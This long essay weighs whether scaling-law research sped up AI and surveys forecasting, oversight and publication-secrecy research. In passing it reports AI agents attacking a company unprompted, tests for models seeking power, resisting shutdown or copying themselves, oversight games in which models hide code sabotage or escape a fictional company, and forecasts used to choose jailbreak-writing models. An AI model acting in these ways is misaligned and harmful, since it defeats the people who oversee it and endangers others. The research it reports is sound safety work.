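One of the best replies to the critics came from a defender on an online forum. He argued that if everyone who worries about AI risk refuses to do capabilities research, the main effect is to leave that research to people who don't worry, and any slowdown is a smaller, indirect effect. He asked how long the delay would have to be to justify that. When a critic asked what difference the worriers had made to GPT-3, he accepted that releasing it had clearly sped AI up without directly benefiting safety, but he still thought it was better for GPT-3 to come early.

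His reason was what researchers call a hardware overhang. Chips keep getting cheaper and faster, so companies that put off building large models can later scale them up suddenly. Paul Christiano has said this concern was a fairly common motivation at OpenAI in its early days. Looking back, he thought the effect had been real, and he guessed that it mattered more than all the extra safety work the community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly.

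The critics reply that early scaling increases the supply of chips available later, because when OpenAI trains larger models, Microsoft orders more chips and Nvidia expands production. Their argument is stronger for the years after ChatGPT, when AI companies bought chips in enormous numbers, than for 2020, when a single large training run was a small part of the market.

The defenders' remaining argument, which Danny Hernandez had already made in 2020, is that early knowledge gave people time to prepare. But a forecast helps only if someone acts on it, and companies could act on this one at least as easily as governments.

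### What other labs were building

The best way to test the claim that the race would have sped up anyway is to compare what other labs built before and after the scaling-law paper of January 2020.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 8.3 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
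| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| January 2021 | Switch Transformer | Google | 1.6 trillion* |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 200 billion |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | 1.75 trillion* |
| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion |
| December 2021 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 billion |
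| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion |

*These models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so their size overstates the compute they need.

Companies were already scaling up their models before the scaling-law paper came out. Microsoft announced Turing-NLG less than three weeks after the paper, so its engineers must have started earlier. The largest language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, to 17 billion a year later. Google's researchers already had a reason to want bigger models without a scaling law. In the T5 paper, Colin Raffel and colleagues cited the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually work best.

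However, this growth wasn't completely independent of Amodei's group. Nvidia's model closely followed the design of the group's GPT-2. The jump from 17 billion parameters to 175 billion in three months was also far larger than any earlier step by a rival.

Some later papers cite the scaling laws as a reason for their choices. William Fedus, Barret Zoph and Noam Shazeer designed Google's Switch Transformer to have as many parameters as possible for a given amount of computation per token, and said they were "heeding" the results of Jared Kaplan and colleagues. In DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues described Kaplan's power law and then wrote, "As a result, the field has been training larger and larger models". They added that many developers had followed Kaplan's paper and GPT-3 in training on about 300 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model.

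In China, GPT-3 seems to have mattered more than the formulas. A team from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of AI released a Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters about six months after GPT-3, and Huawei released its 200-billion-parameter model five months later. Both teams began their papers by referring to GPT-3. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China would have got $1 billion for the technology without a clear idea of what it would be good for.

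The work that researchers cite may not be what persuaded the people who approved the budget. But Hoffmann's group was in a good position to know why its own field had changed direction, so the claim that the paper influenced rivals is well supported.

The advice that rivals followed was partly wrong, which reduces the harm they could have done with it. Microsoft and Nvidia used about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP to train Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion tokens. That was almost 50% more compute than the roughly 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Chinchilla, a much smaller model that did better on most tests.

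The table also casts doubt on Hao's claim that Google's leaders held back until ChatGPT. PaLM took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3, and Google published it seven months before ChatGPT came out. Google's executives were willing to fund such a model, though they may have been reluctant to sell it.

### A low and a high estimate

No one can know what would have happened in 2020 without the scaling papers, but compute figures give a rough idea of how far ahead of the trend GPT-3 was. The largest T5 model took about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP and GPT-3 about 3.1 × 10²³, which is 9.5 times as much, or 3.25 doublings. If the compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, as OpenAI estimated in 2018, it would have grown from T5's level in October 2019 to GPT-3's level in September 2020, 11 months later. With the later estimate of 5.7 months per doubling, it would have taken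 until May 2021. GPT-3 was therefore between four and eleven months ahead of the trend, though these figures may be too low because the trend includes OpenAI's own earlier models.

Some critics think the gap was far larger. One guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That guess covers everything OpenAI did, not just the scaling papers, but the high estimate below still uses three years.

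Only part of that delay would remain by the time AI becomes dangerous, because a company that started late would have had better chips and could have caught up. The research on scaling laws also accounts for only part of GPT-3's lead, since OpenAI already had a supercomputer on the way and executives who wanted to use it. The percentages below are judgements.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
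| Delay to a model like GPT-3 without the group | 4 months | 11 months | 36 months |
| Share of the delay that lasts | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Speed-up from all the group's work at OpenAI | 0.8 months | 5.5 months | 29 months |
| Share due to the scaling-law research | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Speed-up from the scaling-law research | 2 days | 6 weeks | 14 months |

The low column is based on Christiano's view that faster progress later on cancels most of an early delay. The high column is based on the assumptions that early scaling also led companies to build more chips, and that OpenAI wouldn't have dared to train a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 without a formula that predicted the result.

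The evidence fits the middle column best. A three-year delay is hard to believe because Microsoft had a 17-billion-parameter model in February 2020 and Huawei could train one with 200 billion parameters the following year. Four months is also hard to believe, because no rival is known to have planned a run of GPT-3's size before OpenAI showed that one worked. Publishing the scaling laws, as opposed to using them inside OpenAI, must have had a smaller effect than the one shown in the bottom row.

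One can convert the months into risk using the forum commenter's guess that each halving of the time left before superintelligence reduces the future's value by up to 1%. If ten years remained in 2020, a speed-up of six weeks would add about 0.02 percentage points of risk, and one of 14 months about 0.2. The founders' work would have been worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than that, which is a modest requirement for a company that hopes to change how a whole industry behaves. But the table covers only OpenAI, so it leaves out any speed-up from Anthropic's later competition with OpenAI, which the critics consider just as serious.

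### Amodei asks for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wanted them to spend it running labs more carefully, aligning models, understanding what happens inside them, and testing them.

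He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement including China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

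By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days.

Amodei does not concede in the essay that the group should have slowed down in 2020. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense even in 2023, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If that is right, an extra month in 2020 was worth much less than one is now. Bringing the whole timeline forward by six weeks would also not shorten the final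 stretch, when researchers have capable models to study.

That reasoning works only if most useful safety research has to wait for capable models. People who think, like Nate Soares, that some alignment problems need decades of slow conceptual work will see a month lost in 2020 as a full month lost, as will people who worry that governments can't keep up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the world is more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

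The comparison with bacteria also weakens one of the original reasons for scaling. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values", so that people could train it with feedback. If even the models of 2023 were too primitive to teach researchers much about the alignment of dangerous systems, safety research gained little from having GPT-3 early. Defenders would then have to rely on arguments about the hardware overhang, the value of forecasts, or the influence Anthropic later gained.

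The response to the essay somewhat supports the argument from influence. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind backed the proposal, and that OpenAI also promised to let in independent evaluators. The head of a small research group would probably not have got that response. But the endorsements required little of the people who made them, and the harder parts of the plan depend on governments. Alberto adds that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's leadership dismissed the idea as a Cold War tactic.

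Some Anthropic staff doubt that the company's place at the frontier has made the race safer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon left the company that September, saying Anthropic and OpenAI were both "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger. Hubinger believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one.

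Slowing down has also become much harder. In early 2020, a few people at OpenAI could have delayed a model of GPT-3's size for some months by training a smaller one. Amodei's plan requires rival companies to agree on limits, the US government to relax competition law so they can discuss them, and eventually China to accept checks. Axios's report on the labs' pleas for restraint quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. A delay in 2020 would have been less useful than one now, in Amodei's view, but far fewer people would have had to agree to it.

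## What scaling research has given to forecasting and safety

Dario Amodei and his colleagues at OpenAI gave forecasting as one of the reasons for their scaling research. The value of such forecasts depends on whether they predict dangerous abilities and whether anybody acts on them. Safety researchers want to know whether next year's model will be able to deceive its testers or help someone make a nerve agent, and they can't determine that from a predicted loss of, say, 2.37.

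### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes this gap and argues that researchers should try to close it. Everyone who wrote it worked at Anthropic, including Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. According to the paper, loss falls smoothly as models grow, and average performance over many tasks tends to improve with it, but a particular ability can stay near zero over a wide range of sizes and then appear. The paper compares this to the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any one day. A single task is a tiny part of what a language model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss hardly moves.

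Their clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Every version under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing would score 25%, and the full model scored 60%. A developer who had tested only the small models would have had little reason to expect the larger models' scores.

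Some abilities also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to test for them. Ganguli and colleagues asked language models to predict whether people who had been arrested would reoffend, a task they believe no language model should do. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk score used in the American justice system. When the prompt mentioned race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.2 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.9 times for COMPAS.

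Ganguli and colleagues wanted a systematic study of how often sudden jumps happen, on what kinds of task, and whether anything gives warning of them. Their impression was that jumps occurred in a minority of tasks but weren't rare. They suggested looking for the causes inside the network, which is also the aim of developmental interpretability.

They acknowledged that scaling laws "de-risk" investment, because a company can calculate what a model will cost and roughly how good it will be on average. So in 2022 the reliable part of the science was already useful to investors, while the part that safety researchers most needed was still missing. One exception was the toxicity of the text that models produced, which rose smoothly with model size, so a developer could have predicted it.

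### Forecasting GPT-4

The best-known test of a forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained a series of small models in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It then fitted a curve to their loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is compute and *c* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, as in the formula that Tom Henighan and colleagues used in 2020. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results, and the model's final loss was very close to it.

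OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write code. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems in Python, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI found that this approximately held:

average of −log(pass rate) = *αC*^−*k*

An example with invented numbers shows why the logarithm helps. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of its pass rate (*k* = 0.3). The pass rate then rises from 2% to 14%, then 38%, then 61%. Someone who checked only whether the model usually solved the problem would see it go from failure to success. The formula describes the same change as steady progress, which researchers could have predicted by measuring the early, rare successes.

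OpenAI recorded its coding predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the report. They were nearly as accurate for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method works only for problems that every model in the series solves at least once, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. This is a serious limit for safety, because the most worrying abilities may be ones that small models never show. OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, earlier models had got worse with size on a task that involved judging a bet by its odds instead of its result, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

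This forecast clearly depended on the scaling laws, and it is very useful to a developer. OpenAI wanted GPT-4 to be predictable mainly because a run of that size is too expensive to adjust and repeat. It also cited safety, since knowing a model's abilities before training "can improve decisions around alignment, safety, and deployment". But the report contains no example of a decision that the forecast changed, and performance on ordinary Python problems would be an odd basis for one. OpenAI would very probably have developed the method for commercial reasons alone. It also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders could not use the result to make their own forecasts.

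### Are the jumps real?

Forecasting models' abilities would be easier if their sudden jumps were partly an illusion. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and the model gets credit only if all four digits are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, and the digits are independent, it answers 6% of such sums correctly. At 70% per digit it answers 24%, and at 90% it answers 66%, so the score rises faster and faster as accuracy per digit improves steadily. When the three researchers gave credit for partly correct answers, Quanta Magazine reported, the models' progress at addition looked gradual and predictable.

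A pass mark has the same effect, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows with a score that rises in proportion to the logarithm of scale. If the score rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in size and the pass mark is 60, a model that scores 59 fails, while one twice as large scores 62 and passes. The result changes from fail to pass even though the score follows the same steady trend throughout.

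Schaeffer went further than the evidence when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that people could stop worrying about large models developing unpredictable abilities. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with two continuous measures on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, C-Eval. The measures were the probability that the model gave to the correct answer and the squared error of its probabilities. On both exams, performance still started to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

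The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that jumps remain when the metric changes on other tasks too, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols. It also criticises the measure that Schaeffer's group used to count jumps. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an "emergence score" of 8.5, too low to count as a jump, even though performance obviously leaps between the last two. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures change abruptly at the same time in small models.

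A third explanation is random variation between training runs. Developers start each run from different random numbers, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that these numbers can determine whether a model of a given size learns a skill. If 10% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at a larger one, a company that trains one model of each size will probably see a failure followed by a success, even though the odds improved smoothly. It might also see two failures and wrongly conclude that the ability is far off. They found this pattern in artificial tasks, grammar and multiple-choice questions, and it remained when they used continuous measures.

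For someone worried about misuse, the pass-or-fail score may be the right one, because a program for breaking into a bank is no use to a thief unless it fully works. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that whether a jump in ability is a mirage depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. Schaeffer's group contributed a way to get a warning. If partial success improves steadily in small models, testers can estimate when complete success will follow, provided they know which task to watch and have a sensible way to give partial credit. The same measure would be just as useful to a developer checking whether a new training method is working.

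Du and colleagues suggest another kind of warning. If an ability appears at a known loss, a developer can use a scaling law to estimate how much compute is needed to reach that loss. But someone has to find the threshold first, usually by training a model that crosses it, so the warning would help the companies that follow more than the leading one.

### How often task forecasts work

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that governments and economists also want forecasts of particular abilities, for regulation and taxation as well as safety. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often the simplest kind of forecast is possible. They tested whether scores on each of 46 tasks from an earlier study closely followed a straight line when plotted against a suitably transformed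 loss. Scores did so on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, they jumped, fell as models improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy to read, or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up could alter the results. Models trained on one collection of web text looked better at answering questions in a conversation than models trained on another when the team measured loss on ordinary text, but the order reversed when the team measured loss on computer code. The team also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three showed a different kind of trend in each group's results. On one common-sense test, the score followed a clean line in one study but rose and fell irregularly in the other, where the questions had fewer answer choices.

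The 39% figure comes from a single set of experiments on ordinary benchmarks, so it is not the chance of successfully predicting a dangerous ability. Lourie, Hu and Cho also sorted the curves after seeing all the results, which is easier than making a forecast in advance. However, they attribute the problem to current practice and say that better methods might fix it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise describes forecasts of task performance as much noisier than forecasts of loss, but cites controlled experiments in which accuracy followed a simple law.

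One improvement is to let the model try each problem many times. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) took OpenAI's law for coding, added a constant and applied it to school mathematics problems. The measure was the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

−log(pass rate in *k* attempts) = *E*₀ + *C*₀ / *C*^α

Forecasters can adjust *k*, the number of attempts a model gets, to change how predictable the results are. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average. It will nearly always look incapable if it gets one try, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries. A safety tester could therefore give a model many tries to look for a dangerous ability that it still rarely shows.

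Scaling research has also given developers less than they hoped for. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, wrote that scaling laws had promised inexpensive experiments but "six years later, they have yet to fully deliver". They found that the main obstacle was tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. They couldn't see a usable law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. They could see one with 64, but it predicted the larger models accurately only with 256. Small models were harder to tune, as 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

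The paper bears on dual use because it proposes a method as well as identifying a problem. The team used the method to settle where one component of a Transformer should go, a question that had taken the field years. Each of the smallest models trains in under an hour on one chip, so a company or a university could test other designs the same way with little compute. If the method spreads, developers will get more of the speed-up that critics feared in 2020.

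Lourie, Cho and colleagues also rely on earlier evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities, even if nobody knows in advance what those abilities are. This holds only for models trained on the same data. A company that keeps its data fixed can therefore use loss to compare designs, but a government can't use it to compare models from two companies that train on different text.

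### Predicting rare harmful answers

Some forecasts are about a finished model rather than a future one. A company may test a chatbot on a few thousand questions before releasing it to people who ask billions. If each question has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, a test with 1,000 questions has about a 1% chance of producing them, but a million questions will almost certainly produce them at least once.

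Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated such risks from small samples. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and Kaplan was one of the authors. They measured the probability that each test question would draw out a harmful answer, even if the answer never appeared. Then they studied how the probability for the worst question grows as the number of questions goes up. If *p* is that probability and *n* the number of questions, the method assumes that

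−log(−log *p*) = *A* + *B* log *n*

Each tenfold increase in questions shrinks the negative logarithm of *p* by the same fraction. Suppose the top 1 in 100 questions reaches a probability of 1 in a million, and the top 1 in 1,000 reaches 1 in 100,000. The negative logarithm has fallen by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to 9.6 and then 8.0. So the worst of 100,000 questions should have a probability of about 1 in 3,000, roughly 30 times the highest seen in the test.

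To check the method, the researchers used a version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests and had it write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these questions and compared it with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of the forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten. This rose to 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast results for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

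The researchers also used multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that gave the assistant a job, such as giving health advice. The average error in the predicted probability was 0.05, but a model's choice in an invented scenario may be weak evidence of what it would do in a real one.

Jones and colleagues based their formula on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. The theory is older than the scaling laws of 2020, and the formula concerns the number of questions put to one model of fixed size. The scaling laws may have made the researchers more inclined to look for a power law, but a statistician could have found this one without that earlier work.

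The method does little to make a model more capable, so it comes close to the standard that Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika set for safety research. But it gives companies a cheaper way to avoid a scandal, and it could also help attackers. In one experiment, researchers used the forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing prompts that break through safeguards. This choice was right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the difference between the models was large. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time.

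Jones and colleagues hoped that developers would use the forecasts to fix problems before release and to monitor models afterwards. They don't report that the method delayed or changed any release, and it's unclear whether it has affected one since. They tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, and always drew the test questions from the same source as the ones they predicted, so the tests didn't cover how real attackers change their approach when something fails.

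### Can weaker models oversee stronger ones?

If AI systems become better than people at most things, people may have to rely on weaker, trusted systems to check stronger ones. Researchers call this scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well it works as the gap between the two grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", and gave each model a rating in each role. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning is

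1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G) / 400))

*E*_H and *E*_G are the ratings of Houdini and Guard. The team then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once the model has mastered the game. A simple counting game roughly followed that pattern.

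| Game | Guard's task | As models improve | Successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one killer among them | Both improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Only the Guard improves | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Both improve, Houdini faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Mainly the Guard improves | 9.4% |

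The percentages come from a calculation in which oversight proceeds in steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are each safer, but all of them have to succeed. If skill rises point for point with general ability, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability, then the Guard wins half the time against a Houdini 400 points more able. With one model in between, it wins 76% of the time at each step and 58% overall. With two in between, it wins 82% at each step but 56% overall, slightly less than with one.

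Debate did far better than the other games, which is useful for choosing an oversight method. But oversight failed almost half the time even in debate, and success rates fell further for stronger systems. The games also only roughly represent the real problem. A model told to play an escaping AI is not trying to escape, and two advanced debaters might work together to fool the judge. In the sabotage game, stronger Houdinis did better because more of their sabotaged programs worked, though the working ones were no harder to detect.

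Engels and colleagues borrowed the idea of fitting curves across models of different strength, but they used votes on chatbots, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had used compute and loss. A developer gains little from the measurements themselves but could gain more from better oversight. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, if a weaker system can accurately judge a stronger one, its feedback could also make the stronger one more capable. RLHF, a method for supervising models, has already become a way to build better products. Engels and colleagues don't report any company changing its oversight plans because of their results, though a failure rate between 48% and 91% would be a reason to do so.

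### Who acted on the forecasts

Anthropic's founders acted on their own forecasts, but persuading others was harder. In his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that people who wanted to handle AI responsibly could see where the trend was going, but most policymakers and companies thought it best to leave the industry alone. He accepts that they had some excuse, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take and a detailed law might have missed them. Anthropic therefore supported laws, including California's SB 53 in 2025, that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

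According to Amodei, the evidence became undeniable with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously AI could threaten computer security. He now wants mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models. If he is right about what changed people's minds, a finished model persuaded them more than years of scaling curves had. That weakens the defence of scaling research that early forecasts gave people time to prepare, because most of society didn't use the time.

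The general finding that more compute makes models more capable has had a clearer effect on safety rules. The first version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, from 2023, required staff to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which places extra duties on its developer. The compulsory testing that Amodei proposed would also apply above a compute threshold.

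Under these rules, compute determines which models get a closer look, and testers then find out what those models can do, so none of the rules depends on predicting when a particular ability will appear. Lawmakers could have set such a threshold without Kaplan's exponents, using the rougher evidence from Baidu in 2017 and OpenAI's 2018 estimates of compute. As algorithms improve, developers can also train increasingly capable models without reaching a fixed threshold. If a 25-fold gain in efficiency like the one Danny Hernandez described in 2020 happened again, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP with only 4 × 10²³, far below the European threshold.

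## Publication rules at MIRI, Conjecture and Anthropic

Three organisations that worry about AI risk made it a rule to withhold discoveries that could speed up AI. From 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) withheld most of its results. In 2022, Conjecture began sorting its projects by who was allowed to know about them. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, though it continued to publish safety research.

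### MIRI's private research

MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was studying how to align advanced AI long before useful language models existed. In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then its head, announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

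MIRI was looking for new foundations for machine learning, designed from the start so that people could understand and steer the result. Soares couldn't predict whether success would also help people build stronger AI. He explained that the work might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower limit for each number. This shows how large rounding errors could be but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing something similar would be safe. Or the work might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise images by itself but which people relied on to develop image recognition. An insight of that kind might take years to speed up AI, and by then nobody could withdraw it.

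Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI's staff think. They had been avoiding ideas that they might have to check for danger before mentioning them to anyone, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Under the new rule, they could discuss an idea first and decide later whether to release it. They would also save time explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders. Soares compared these ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced them to a few equations. These arguments would apply even if the research posed no danger.

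Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and outside researchers working on the same problems would lose a collaborator. He still expected the research to go faster overall.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that the programme had largely failed, and that Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, and in 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book calling for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI now publishes its policy proposals openly, since they can't work unless governments read them.

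Outsiders never saw MIRI's work, so they can't tell whether secrecy contributed to its failure. The secrecy probably prevented little harm. Soares had pointed out that if ordinary deep learning was already close to human-level AI, MIRI's ideas were unlikely to influence how companies built it. Companies have since made a great deal of progress by scaling up deep learning. Anyone who has a similar idea today can't learn from MIRI's failed attempts.

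### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covered only information that could help someone build artificial general intelligence sooner. The obvious examples were code, techniques and theories for training networks faster. Conjecture also wanted to hide its use of, or even interest in, any publicly known training technique, because revealing this could draw attention to the technique.

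| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to open it further |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project, and the company's coordinator |
| Private | Certain groups, such as Conjecture's staff | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nobody |

Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Staff could make a new project secret just by asking, and Leahy had to justify any refusal. Projects that could conceivably advance capabilities were to start as secret. Anyone, including executives, who leaked a secret on purpose would lose their job.

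Conjecture kept secrets even from its own staff because a leak becomes more likely as more people know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%.

Asking outsiders before publishing also helps with the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a risky act to happen when any one of many actors can take it alone, because the most optimistic one may go ahead. Suppose ten groups make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, if they decide independently, but almost zero if all ten have to agree.

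Requiring everyone to agree before a finding is released can keep harmless findings secret. If each of ten people independently has a 10% chance of objecting, they will release a harmless finding only about 35% of the time. One reader of Conjecture's policy noticed that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. The policy also couldn't stop another group from publishing the same discovery.

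Conjecture published some research under these rules. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues released early results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating the concepts that a network mixes together in its internal activity. Anthropic and others later developed the method further. Outsiders can't know how many projects stayed secret or what they would have led to. When the policy came out, a reader asked Conjecture to report after six months on how it was working, but acknowledged that the policy might prevent such a report. Conjecture later turned to designing AI that reasons in ways people can follow, and Leahy became a prominent campaigner for international limits on AI.

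### Anthropic and the first Claude

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic described research that makes AI better at tasks in general, such as work on more efficient training or better reinforcement learning algorithms. It said, "We generally don't publish this kind of work", and explained that it didn't want to speed up progress.

Anthropic put methods for making models more helpful, honest and harmless in a separate category, "alignment capabilities", which included RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. It called research on whether models are really aligned "alignment science", which included mechanistic interpretability, the study of what calculations a network performs. The rule against publishing didn't apply to either category.

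Anthropic was sorting research by its purpose, which is a poor guide to its effects, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued. It published Constitutional AI, a method that reduces the need for human feedback, even though it mentions the method as an early sign that AI is beginning to speed up its own development. Anthropic defended such work by arguing that later safety techniques build on it, and that companies may invest more in safety if doing so makes their models more valuable.

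The rule may have been less mechanical in practice. In a statement quoted in *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, Anthropic said that it considered no area of research automatically safe to publish, weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and had a formal review for difficult cases. The person who quoted the statement noted that the procedure didn't seem to be public.

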